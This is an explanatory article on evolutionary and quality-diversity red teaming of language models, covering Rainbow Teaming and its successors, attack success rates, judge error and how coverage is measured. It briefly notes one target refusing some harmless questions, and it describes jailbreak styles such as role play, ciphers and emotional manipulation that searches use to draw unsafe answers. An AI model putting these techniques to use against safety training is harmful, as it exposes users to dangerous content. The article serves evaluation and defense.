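# Can evolutionary search over prompts find failures that human testers miss, and how can coverage be measured?

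## How prompts are evolved, and what would count as a new failure

Evolutionary search over prompts is an automated way to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program starts with a small set of test prompts, which are texts like those a user would send to the model. It alters and recombines them, sends the results to the model, and keeps the ones that bring the model closest to misbehaving. After several thousand rounds, most of the prompts in the set cause misbehavior. Developers use them to find weaknesses before the public does, and often to train the model to resist them.

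People first did this work by hand, and many still do. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes the usual case for automation: manual testing takes skilled staff, planning and time, while an automated system can run continuously, at lower cost and more comprehensively. The lower cost is easy to believe, but the claim of comprehensiveness is harder to accept because it implies that somebody knows how many failures there are to find.

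### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. The model under test is the target. The attacker is the person, program or model that writes the test prompts. The judge is the model, rule or sometimes person that decides whether the target's response is a failure, or how bad it is.

Suppose an attacker asks a target what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize. She won only two, in 1903 and 1911, and the target should point this out. If it names a year instead, the judge records a failure. Harmless failures like this make a reasonable test bed. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which evolves prompts to fill a grid of risks and styles, also searched for trivia questions that a target answers wrongly.

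The usual measure in such a test is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, prompts or scenarios in which the judge finds a failure. The result depends heavily on which of these is counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31. The winning method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one, while the rival got a single response per request. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that succeeds on only 1% of single tries would therefore have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023, 50 times each, using a setting that makes replies vary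 more. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study, with a different judge, had put the single-try figure at 31%.

Judges also make mistakes, which affect the measured failure rate. If α is the true share of failures, TPR is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, then the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that both truly fail half the time, under a judge that is 80% accurate on each. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first target, the measured rate is 0.60. With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, it is 0.46, so the second target looks safer than it is. Evolutionary search makes this worse because it breeds new prompts from those the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by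 mistake.

None of this matters much when red teaming serves as what the same paper calls an "existence proof", because one verified failure shows that the failure exists, whatever its rate. To show that a search finds new kinds of failure, a single well-checked example of an unknown kind is more useful than a high success rate on known ones.

### Why a search for the best prompt converges

Evolutionary search repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps those that score best. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains its terms, which come from biology. A candidate's score is its fitness. Mutation changes a candidate at random, and crossover builds a new one from parts of two parents. Selection picks the parents, usually with a bias towards high fitness. When the candidates are prompts, fitness is normally the judge's score, and a language model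 often mutates the prompts by rewriting them. A mutation of the Curie question might swap in another laureate or lengthen the sentence. A crossover might join its false premise to the opening of another question.

The bias towards high fitness can nearly eliminate a family of questions that works almost as well as another. Suppose the stock is split evenly between questions built on false premises, which score 0.8 on average, and questions built on trick arithmetic, which score 0.6. If each question leaves offspring in proportion to its score, and offspring stay in their parents' family, the ratio of false-premise to arithmetic questions grows by a factor of 4/3 every generation. After ten generations it is about 18 to 1, and false-premise questions make up 95% of the stock.

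Real searches behave much like this. Mouret and Clune note that evolutionary algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with the usual devices for encouraging variety. In earlier work on simulated soft robots, most bodies within a run were alike, and the researchers got variety by pooling separate runs. Samvelyan and colleagues describe the same loss of diversity in searches that optimise prompts for a single objective. A search that discards mediocre candidates can also miss very good ones that would have evolved from them.

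Quality-diversity search is meant to address both problems by looking for many different good candidates instead of one best candidate. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes the aim as finding the best possible performer in every region of a space of behaviours, with all regions counting equally. Candidates compete only with others in the same region, so a trick-arithmetic question need not outscore the best false-premise question to stay in the stock, provided the two fall in different regions.

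### MAP-Elites on a two-by-two grid

Among quality-diversity algorithms, prompt searches most often borrow MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced. The user chooses a fitness measure and a few features of interest, then divides each feature into ranges or categories. Each combination of these is one cell in a grid. A candidate's values for the features form its descriptor, which determines its cell.

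1. Generate some candidates at random. Score each one, work out its descriptor and put it in the matching cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant, by mutation, crossover or both.
3. Score the copy and work out its descriptor.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, store it there. If the cell has an occupant, keep whichever scores higher and discard the other.
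5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The stored collection is called the archive. This example run uses trivia questions and invented scores, where 0 means the target answered correctly and 1 means it was confidently wrong. The two features, topic (science or sport) and length (short or long), give four cells.

| Question | Parent | Cell it belongs to | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
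| A | none, random start | science, short | 0.2 | stored |
| B | none, random start | sport, short | 0.4 | stored |
| C | A | science, long | 0.6 | stored, cell was empty |
| D | B | sport, short | 0.3 | discarded, B scores higher |
| E | C | science, short | 0.9 | replaces A |

Question E shows why keeping several cells helps. The best short science question descends from a long one, so a question kept in one cell led to progress in another. Question B, with a score of 0.4, would soon drop out of an ordinary search. It stays here because it competes only within its own cell, where no better question has been found.

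Coverage is the share of a stated set that the search has reached. In this grid, the search has filled three of the four cells, so coverage is 75%. The QD-score is the sum of the quality scores of all cells, with empty cells counted as 0. Here that is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.9, out of a possible 4. Pugh and colleagues use the QD-score as their main measure, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still reports both coverage and QD-score.

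If a sixth question lands in the long sport cell with a score of 0.1, coverage rises to 100% and the QD-score to 2.0, even though the target handled the question almost perfectly. If the judge counts scores above 0.5 as failures, the archive still holds failures in two of its four cells. Coverage counts every cell that contains a prompt, whether or not the target failed on it.

The same thing happens at full scale. Pugh and colleagues evolved controllers for robots in a maze, on a grid of 1,024 cells with a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs of plain MAP-Elites scored above 950,000. Three runs filled every cell but scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many cells held robots that never got out of a dead end. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran MAP-Elites against language models on a grid of 625 cells. For GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model,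 the search filled 72% of the cells and reached a QD-score of 213, but no cell was above the failure threshold. GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, had 146 failing cells but a lower QD-score of 166. Many middling scores can add up to more than a smaller number of serious ones, so a reader also needs the count of failing cells.

A broader search also tends to find weaker solutions in each cell. On simulated soft robots, Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than two conventional evolutionary algorithms did with the same number of evaluations, but its solutions fell further short of the best known for their cells. The conventional algorithms had concentrated their evaluations on very few cells. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary, but the trade-off follows from the design, because spreading a fixed number of evaluations over more cells leaves fewer for each.

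### New wording, newly filled cells and new failure classes

A search can find "new" failures in three senses. The least demanding is new wording, where a prompt makes the target fail and its exact text was not in the stock. The next is a newly filled cell, which is a combination of features that the search had not reached before. The most demanding is a new failure class. A failure class is a group of failures that share a mechanism, so that one explanation or one repair would address them all, and it is new if nobody had recorded that mechanism.

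The Curie question shows how much these can differ. Combining 500 famous scientists and athletes with five honours and four phrasings gives 10,000 questions, each crediting a person with one honour too many. If the target accepts every premise, the judge records 10,000 differently worded failures. With short and long versions, the questions also fill all four cells of the toy grid. Yet every failure has the same mechanism, the target's acceptance of a false premise, which was already on record after the first question. A developer who trained the target to check premises could remove them all.

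Classifying a failure takes a further experiment. One could ask the target how many Nobel Prizes Curie won, without any premise. If it answers "two", it has the fact and the premise caused the error. If it answers "three", it has the fact wrong, which calls for a different repair. A judge that sees only the original exchange cannot separate the two cases, because both produce the same wrong answer. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) argues that automated red teaming has this problem in general, because most systems record what worked without stating the condition that made it work, so a defender learns that the target failed but not where to repair it. The system in that paper stores explanations that further evidence can refute.

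A grid does not settle whether a failure is new. One class of failure can spread over many cells, as the false premises did. Samvelyan and colleagues warn that near-identical prompts can fill an archive whose categories overlap. Different classes can also fall in the same cell. If a false-premise question and a trick-arithmetic question are both short questions about science, MAP-Elites keeps the higher scorer and discards the other. If the discarded question was the only example of its class, the search has found a new failure class and lost it. The user also fixes the grid's features in advance. Mouret and Clune concede that their algorithm cannot add kinds of cell that were absent from the original grid, so a failure that differs in a feature nobody chose will not stand out.

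Software testers have had the same difficulty for years. Fuzz testing feeds a program masses of altered inputs to make it crash, and researchers commonly ranked the tools by the number of "unique" crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out that one tool can produce more crashing inputs than another without finding more bugs. Its experiments showed that the standard automatic rules for grouping crashes match them poorly to root causes. *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports that a single bug is counted several times if it crashes the program along different paths, and that some rules merge separate bugs into one. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) finds no obvious relationship between the number of faults and the number of regions in which inputs fail, so the pattern of failing inputs doesn't reveal how many faults there are. Software researchers could at least look for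 a faulty line of code, but a language model has no such line, so its failure classes rest on weaker evidence.

Some red-teaming systems report a novelty score. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty as distance from the starting prompts and from public benchmark patterns. This is a reasonable guard against copying, but distance is an imperfect measure of whether a failure is new. A distant prompt may use an old mechanism in unfamiliar words, and a prompt that differs from a known one by a single phrase could exploit something nobody had noticed.

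### What "missed by human testers" would require

To show that human testers missed a class of failure, a study needs a record of what they found, comparable effort and access for the testers and the search, and one rule for sorting both sets of findings into classes. Few fields of testing have met all three requirements, and red teaming has particular trouble with each.

Public competitions supply some of the record of known attacks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) drew on the prompts that people submitted to a large prompt-hacking contest. It listed the techniques already in the literature, merged those with similar definitions and added attacks from the contest that nobody had described before. People, too, find new attacks when somebody collects the results. The record will always have gaps because companies do much of their testing in private, so a class of attack that is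 missing from it may be one that people found but did not publish.

Effort matters because more attempts make a failure more likely to turn up. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a particular failure, whether a person or a search makes it. A person who makes 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure, while a search with 15,000 queries, the budget in Munshi and colleagues, is practically certain to find it. If the person missed it, that would reflect only the number of attempts. Hours, money and queries are all reasonable measures of effort, but there is no fixed way to convert between them, so a fair study would report all three. It would also take account of access, because an attacker who sees the judge's score after every attempt can improve in a way that one working without it cannot.

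Comparisons between human testers and automated search should account for the instructions each receives, as well as effort and access. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to human and automated red teams, and classifies the automated systems by, among other things, how their instructions steer them towards particular harms. If people are told to explore freely while a program gets a list of harms with worked examples, or vice versa, differences in what they find may come from the instructions.

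The findings then need to be sorted into classes, and the choice of scheme alone can make some of them look new. The HackAPrompt taxonomy has 29 techniques. *SoK* (2026), which breaks down the ways of planting instructions in the text a model processes, maps these techniques onto its own scheme. Some become combinations of its categories, and others fall outside it because they describe the attacker's goal or the delivery channel rather than the form of the prompt. If a study sorted the human findings with a coarse scheme and the machine's with a fine one, the machine would appear to have discovered classes that people had already found under a broader name. Sorting both sets with the same scheme avoids this, preferably with a sorter who does not know which findings came from people and which from the machine.

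Precedents from ordinary software are mildly encouraging for automation. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) recounts a comparison of manual tests, automated random tests and user reports on real software with real bugs. The three sources uncovered largely complementary kinds of fault, so the random tests also missed faults that the other sources found. The comparison is close to the right design because it used real records and sorted faults by kind.

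*One evaluation of model-based testing and its automation* (2017) comes closer to the claim that automated search finds failures human testers miss. Automatically generated tests exposed errors in situations so abstruse that the authors believe a human tester would not have found them, though they present this only as a belief. In the same comparison, one suite overlooked two errors that another caught, and the explanation was that somebody forgot. Both kinds of error count as "missed", but a second tester or a checklist can catch an oversight. Supporting the stronger claim, that people would keep missing a failure, requires several people who have time to spare and still do not find it.

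### Why coverage needs a denominator

Coverage is a fraction whose denominator depends on choices people make before the search starts. Suppose a search fills 100 cells. On a grid with two features of ten categories each, coverage is 100%. Adding a third feature with ten categories increases the grid to 1,000 cells and reduces coverage to 10%. With six such features, the grid has a million cells and coverage is 0.01%. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) treats this exponential growth as a basic limitation of fixed grids. Anyone who wants a high percentage can also get one easily by choosing few features and broad categories. In the 2025 system that scores novelty by distance, coverage means how many of six threat categories the search activated. Six out of six is a legitimate result, but it applies only to those categories.

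Even with an agreed grid, the denominator can be uncertain. Some cells are empty because the search failed to reach them, and others because no candidate could belong there, such as a cell for robots with a physically impossible combination of height and weight. Mouret and Clune therefore define coverage as the number of filled cells divided by the number that some candidate could fill. They did not know the second number for any of their experiments, so they used the number of cells that at least one run of any algorithm had filled. This substitute depends on how hard people have searched. In the toy example, if no run had ever filled the long sport cell, coverage after question E would be 3 out of 3. If another run then filled that cell, coverage would drop to 3 out of 4, even though the first archive had not changed.

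Coverage cannot be measured as a share of all possible failures. Possible prompts can be counted, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 10^470 prompts of exactly 100 pieces, but nearly all of them are gibberish, and every search ever run has covered a share indistinguishable from zero. Classes of failure cannot be counted, because researchers identify a mechanism of failure only after seeing it at work, so nobody has a full list. The number of classes also depends on how finely one divides them, and whether a response is a failure depends on a standard that different developers set differently. "The search covered 90% of the model's vulnerabilities" therefore has no definite meaning, whereas "the search found failures in 90 of these 100 cells" does. Ecologists have a similar problem with unseen species, and they estimate what is missing from how often the known species turn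 up in their samples.

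## Rainbow Teaming, which evolves prompts to fill a grid of risks and styles

Researchers at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford released Rainbow Teaming in 2024. It was the first system to attack language models with a quality-diversity search, and several later systems modify it. Earlier automated attackers mostly worked on one harmful request at a time or relied on a single trick. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted a varied set of prompts so that they could diagnose a model's weaknesses thoroughly and train the model to resist the attacks the search found.

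The main Rainbow Teaming experiments use a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each of its 100 cells. The risk category is the kind of harmful content the prompt tries to elicit from the target model, such as fraud, cybercrime or self-harm. The attack style is how the prompt tries to elicit it, such as through role play, slang, misspellings or emotional manipulation.

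### One iteration of the search

Rainbow Teaming relies mainly on two language models, a mutator that rewrites prompts and a judge that compares the target's responses. Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B, a large model from Meta, for both. The mutator first writes starting prompts for the risk categories and gives them styles. The search then repeats six steps.

1. Draw a parent prompt from the archive, with every prompt equally likely. Suppose it comes from the cell for criminal planning and role play.
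2. Choose a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. Suppose this is the cell for fraud and misspellings.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent twice, once to move it to the new risk category and once to give it the new style.
4. Measure how many words and short phrases the result shares with its parent, and discard it if the overlap is too high.
5. Send the new prompt to the target and record the response.
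6. Show the judge this response next to the response to the prompt that already occupies the destination cell. If the judge finds the new one more harmful, the new prompt takes the cell.

The search strongly prefers weak cells in step 2. Each cell's fitness F is the probability of "unsafe" that Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, assigns to the response. *FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later system built on Rainbow Teaming, gives the chance of choosing a cell as proportional to exp((1 − F)/T), where a lower temperature T makes the preference stronger. At the temperature of 0.1 that Samvelyan and colleagues used, the search is e^7, or about 1,100, times as likely to choose a cell with a fitness of 0.2 as one with a fitness of 0.9.

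Plain MAP-Elites makes a mutated copy and then works out which cell it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and assumes that the mutator has followed its instructions. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that if the cell weren't picked first, a classifier could make mistakes when sorting prompts into cells, the mutator might neglect whole categories, and the search would waste iterations on cells that already hold effective prompts.

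### Success rates and what they count

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two small models with safety training. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 classified the responses, and these figures are averages over three runs. Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better, giving unsafe responses to at least 90% of the prompts.

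The rate counts cells, so 92% means that roughly 92 of the 100 cells held a working prompt at the end, not that a new prompt has a 92% chance of succeeding. Each iteration handled a batch of 16 to 64 prompts, so the final 100 were selected from at least 32,000 candidates. The rate also depends on the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The main runs used no system prompt. With an older one that stresses safety, the rate against Llama 2-chat 7B fell to 51%, but the model also refused some harmless questions.

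An archive describes only the model its prompts were evolved against. Samvelyan and colleagues tried each archive's prompts on the other models, drawing four responses per prompt and counting the prompt as successful if any response was unsafe. Prompts evolved against Llama 3 worked on Mistral 82% of the time. Prompts evolved against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time, so a developer would learn almost nothing about Llama 2 from a grid full of Mistral's failures.

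A second experiment compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, an automated attack method that refines prompts for one behaviour at a time. It used JailbreakBench, a published list of 100 harmful behaviours. Both methods used the same mutator, and each prompt again received four responses. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the prompts in a set share, so a lower value means more variety.

| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
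|---|---|---|
| Prompts generated | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful prompts, JailbreakBench classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours reached, JailbreakBench classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Successful prompts, Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours reached, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR on every measure with half as many prompts. A published version of PAIR with a different attacker model reached four behaviours by the JailbreakBench classifier, compared with Rainbow Teaming's seven. But Rainbow Teaming covered either 7% or 41% of the listed behaviours, depending on the judge, and only 8 of its 1,000 prompts succeeded under the stricter judge.

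These figures are far below 92% because the task is harder. Any harmful response about fraud counts as a success in a fraud cell, while a benchmark item requires a specific one. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their undirected search is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour. A failure in the fraud cell therefore shows that the target will help with some fraud, but not how much of the category it would help with.

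### Stepping stones

The main argument for keeping a whole grid is that a prompt in one cell may be a useful starting point for a good prompt in another. Samvelyan and colleagues call such prompts stepping stones, and they tested the idea with two reduced versions of the system. One generates every prompt from scratch, as the starting prompts were, without using the archive. The other keeps the archive but always returns a rewritten prompt to its parent's cell, so prompts can't move between categories. The full system had a higher success rate than either on Llama 2-chat 7B, so both reusing old prompts and letting them move between categories helped.

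The trivia experiment measures how much reuse helps. Its grid sorts questions by topic, question word and length. A question gets a fitness of 1 if it is factual and a stronger model answers it better than the target does. Other questions can still enter empty cells, with a fitness of 0.1, in case they prove useful as parents. When the search reused stored questions as stepping stones, it filled 97% of the cells and reached a mean fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 without reuse. Since stored questions score either 1 or 0.1, these means imply that roughly 90% and 77% of them exposed an error. The version without stepping stones had particular trouble with short questions.

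If a prompt about criminal planning still works after small changes make it about fraud, the two failures probably share a mechanism and belong to one failure class under two labels. The more often prompts can be adapted from one cell to another in this way, the less reason there is to count 92 failing cells as separate weaknesses.

The word-overlap filter in step 4 is a partial remedy. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched it off, success rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. They note that this reuse can help find a failure that does not depend on the category. The filter discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts and made the wording in the archive much more varied. However, more varied wording does not necessarily mean more mechanisms. The filter also compares a prompt only with its own parent,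 so similar prompts from separate lines of descent can both stay.

### What a full grid covers

Any candidate prompt that passes the filter enters its destination cell if the cell is empty, whether or not the target model misbehaves. With tens of thousands of candidates and 100 cells in the safety grid, 100% coverage was practically certain. The share of cells that hold failures is more informative, though its meaning depends on the labels.

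People wrote those labels. The risk categories extend the ones that Llama Guard already used. The styles are well-known ways of manipulating a model, and the researchers wrote examples of each by hand to show the mutator how to apply it. Somebody had to know about role play and be able to demonstrate it before the search could fill the ten role-play cells. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that a future version might discover its own. The feature comparison of automated methods in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) likewise does not list adding new attacks as a feature of Rainbow Teaming.

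The mutator could still produce an unlisted technique while rewriting a prompt. The archive would then store the prompt under the style that the search had specified, so the grid would not show that the technique was new. Somebody would have to read the prompts and compare them with a record of known attacks to find it. Samvelyan and colleagues did not do this, nor did they compare the search with human testers. They present the prompts as a complement to crowd-sourced data, which is a more modest claim than finding failures that people miss.

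The original experiments also tested afterward whether the prompts matched their risk categories. GPT-4 counted any unsafe response as a success, while Llama Guard counted a response only if it violated the category of its cell. Under this stricter criterion, the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%, so most of the harms fell in the intended categories.

This changed when Pala and colleagues reran Rainbow Teaming against the same target with Mistral 7B as the mutator, a model one-tenth the size of the original. GPT-4 still judged 92% of the responses unsafe, but Llama Guard 2, a newer version of the classifier that again required a violation of the assigned category, flagged only 49%. For violent crimes, the two figures were 90% and 0%. Someone relying on GPT-4's verdicts would have concluded that the violent-crime row consisted mostly of violent-crime failures, while Llama Guard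 2 found none.

Part of that gap may come from disagreement between the judges about what counts as harm. When Pala and colleagues added a filter that removed prompts belonging to the wrong risk category, Llama Guard 2's figure rose from 49% to 89%, while GPT-4's fell from 92% to 81%. This suggests that mislabelling was the main cause of the gap, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because Llama Guard 2 both filtered the prompts and produced the score that rose.

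Neither study checked whether prompts matched their assigned attack styles. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reuses the style list to train attackers and assigns each prompt to a cell after generating it, but it had to use a general-purpose model to identify the style because no specialised classifier exists. The ten style columns of Rainbow Teaming therefore record the style requested for each prompt, and it is unknown how often the mutator produced that style.

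### Archives as training data

Wrong labels matter less when the prompts are used to train the target, because a prompt that causes harm is useful whatever its label. Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 prompts from 15 archives for Llama 2-chat 7B. They used a larger model to write safe refusals for 1,200 of them, then trained the target on those prompts and refusals. The attack success rate on the remaining 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, which had contributed nothing to the training data, fell from 14% to 0%. Scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test dropped by less than one percentage point, and helpfulness scores from a rating model were almost unchanged.

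One round of training removed nearly all the failures in the held-out archives, which suggests that the archives contained few separate failure classes, or that the model had learned to refuse this sort of prompt in general. But a fresh run of Rainbow Teaming against the retrained model still ended with a success rate of 39%, so the repair was less complete than 0.3% implies. The 300 held-out prompts had evolved against the old model, and a new search was needed to look for weaknesses in the new one. For a developer, the best argument for the method is probably that it can be run again after every repair.

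### Selection for judge error

All these figures come from judges that make mistakes. Four of the researchers labelled 100 responses from finished archives and agreed with one another 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore treat the two models as adequate substitutes for people, which seems fair for a one-off measurement. The success rate on the same 100 responses was 70% by the human labels, 66% by GPT-4's and 77% by Llama Guard's.

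The same error rate does more damage in a search, because the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts. Suppose a judge scores responses one at a time and wrongly gives 1% of harmless responses the top score. If 32,000 candidates are spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell gets 320. If all 320 in some cell draw harmless responses, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets the top score is 1 − 0.99^320, or 96%. That prompt then occupies the cell and is wrongly counted as having found a failure. Prompts evolved from it may inherit whatever misled the judge.

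Samvelyan and colleagues saw signs of this when they used Llama Guard's score to choose which prompt to keep in each cell. The resulting archive did better than the standard one when judged by Llama Guard but worse when judged by GPT-4, and its prompts were of lower quality. Pala and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Llama Guard 2 to choose the prompts. The attack success rate was 100% as judged by Llama Guard 2 and 78% as judged by GPT-4.

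In a cybersecurity experiment, the search used an automated test called CyberSecEval to decide which prompts drew malicious help from four models. The same test rated 100% of the final prompts as successful on every model. Human experts put the figure at 94% and 92% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones, so by their standard a fifth of the successes the test counted on the larger models were false positives.

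Rainbow Teaming addresses this with pairwise comparison, the method in step 6. In earlier work cited by the paper, language models agreed with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. Comparison also allows further updates to the archive. On a fixed scale, nothing can replace a prompt that has the top score, but a judge that compares responses can always prefer the response to a new prompt. In the experiment with Llama Guard's score, updates became rare after the scores reached their limit, while with comparisons they continued.

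The judge votes several times with the positions of the responses swapped, to reduce the effects of chance and order. Repeated votes cannot remove a consistent error, though. A judge that tended to prefer alarming but practically useless text would do so in every vote. A better safeguard is to measure the final archive with a judge that was not used in the search. GPT-4 meets that condition in the main experiments. Llama Guard is less independent, because its scores influenced the choice of destination cells.

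### More prompts per cell, memory and filters

An archive that holds one prompt per cell discards every runner-up, including any that works by a different mechanism. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit by keeping every prompt that scores above 0.6, where the score is the probability that the judge assigns to "unsafe". Scoring M candidates takes M judgements, whereas comparing them with a cell's m occupants would take M × m.

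After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, a small model from the company Mistral, the RainbowPlus archive held 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for a rerun of Rainbow Teaming. Diversity, which Dang and colleagues define as 1 minus self-BLEU, was 0.84 for both. But because self-BLEU takes a lot of computation on a large set, they calculated it for RainbowPlus using only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. The 0.84 therefore doesn't measure the variety of the other ten thousand or so prompts.

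The success rate also improved. With one set of starting prompts, it was 54% for Rainbow Teaming, 87% for the full RainbowPlus archive and 96% for the reduced one. There is reason for some caution about these numbers, because numerical scoring brings back the problem that pairwise comparison was supposed to limit. A small version of Llama Guard 3 judged prompts during the search, and a larger version, which may share some of its mistakes, judged the final results. RainbowPlus also keeps every false alarm that scores above 0.6, whereas the older design would have kept at most one per cell.

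On a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, while a rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 20.5%. RainbowPlus therefore missed a working attack for at least 14.5% of the requests. Dang and colleagues attribute the gap to RainbowPlus's lack of a warm-up phase to refine its prompts. They still set the dimensions of the grid by hand, and they note that new kinds of harm or attack may fall outside it.

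Overlapping teams in Singapore made two smaller changes. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gave each cell a memory of three earlier prompts with written critiques. The mutator first rewrites a prompt for the risk category without this memory, then uses the memory to rewrite it for the attack style. The attack success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 54% to 74%, but unevenly. It went from 30% to 90% for privacy, stayed at 40% for violent crimes, and stayed at zero for one of the eleven risk categories. Diversity, measured as the evenness of success across risk categories, rose from 0.89 to 0.95 out of 1 even though that category still had no successful attacks. *FERRET*, by Pala and colleagues, generated several rewrites per iteration, filtered them by risk category and chose the best with a model trained for the purpose. This version had a 95% success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B,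 as judged by both GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2.

Neither Toh and colleagues nor Pala and colleagues could reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results. Both teams attribute this mainly to their smaller mutator, since the original 70B model was an in-house version that Meta had not released. Samvelyan and colleagues also withheld the mutation prompts, which contain hand-written examples of each attack style, to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot test how much of the 92% depends on those examples.

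## Two vulnerability maps of 2026, and what their coverage percentages mean

Rainbow Teaming tested so many candidates for its 100 cells that it was almost certain to fill them all. Two studies from 2026 use finer grids and leave many cells empty, so the share of filled cells became one of their main results. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) reports coverage of 16.7%, and *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi et al., 2026) reports between 36% and 72% for three models. These percentages aren't comparable because the grids differ, and neither study's figures measure what share of a model's weaknesses was found.

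### Strategies, encodings and lengths

Rainbow Teaming rewrites the text of its prompts, while Mitra evolves a short recipe that a program turns into a prompt. Each recipe has a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona. The six strategies include role play, claims of authority and hypothetical framing, and the six encodings range from plain text to simple ciphers. Mutation changes one of these parts, and crossover combines two recipes. The advantage of using recipes is that it's easy to see what kind of attack each prompt makes.

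The archive sorts prompts by main strategy, encoding and length, with six categories for each, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. The search tested 30 recipes per generation for up to 30 generations, or about 900 prompts per target. The targets were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The search filled 36 cells, which gives the 16.7% coverage.

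Without the length axis, the grid would have only 36 cells, one for each pair of strategy and encoding. Mitra reports at least ten different pairs per model but doesn't list which pairs the search filled. The archive's 36 filled cells can't all be different pairs. Hypothetical framing accounts for 31% of them, or about 11, but it can pair with only six encodings, so some of those cells must differ only in length. Role play accounts for 8%, or about three cells, so it appeared with at most about half of the encodings. Applying the same limits to all six strategies gives at most about 27 pairs. The same archive would therefore cover between 28% and 75% of a grid without lengths.

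Some of the 216 cells may also be impossible to fill. Every prompt carried the same short placeholder request, so its length depended mostly on the template and the encoding, and some combinations of the two may never produce a very short or very long prompt. Mitra found that the archive stopped growing after about 20 generations and concluded that the budget was sufficient. But the archive would also stop growing if the search had run out of cells it could reach. As with Mouret and Clune's robots, nobody knows how many of the cells can be filled.

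In a later study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) replaced the length axis with harm category and attacked four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The new grid has 288 cells, with eight bins for harm category, but there are only seven categories, so 36 cells always stay empty and coverage cannot exceed 87.5%. Mitra doesn't report coverage for this grid, but success rates for individual runs and categories include 2.8%, 11.1%, 69.4% and 80.6%, which match 1, 4, 25 and 29 out of 36. Those runs had apparently filled all 36 pairs of strategy and encoding in the category concerned. Mitra also tested about 10,000 prompts in each of them, so the larger budget probably helped fill the cells, as well as the change of axis.

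The first study may not have needed evolution, since its 900 prompts were enough to try each of the 36 pairs 25 times. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) compared evolution with simpler searches on a grid of 25 cells. The targets were process reward models, which score the steps of a worked solution, and a failure was an edit that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. With 45 evaluations per problem, MAP-Elites found failures in 10 cells, while random edits and a plain run through the whole grid each found them in 12. Evolution is more useful when a grid is too large to enumerate or when finding a working prompt takes many small improvements.

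### What the first map counts as a failure

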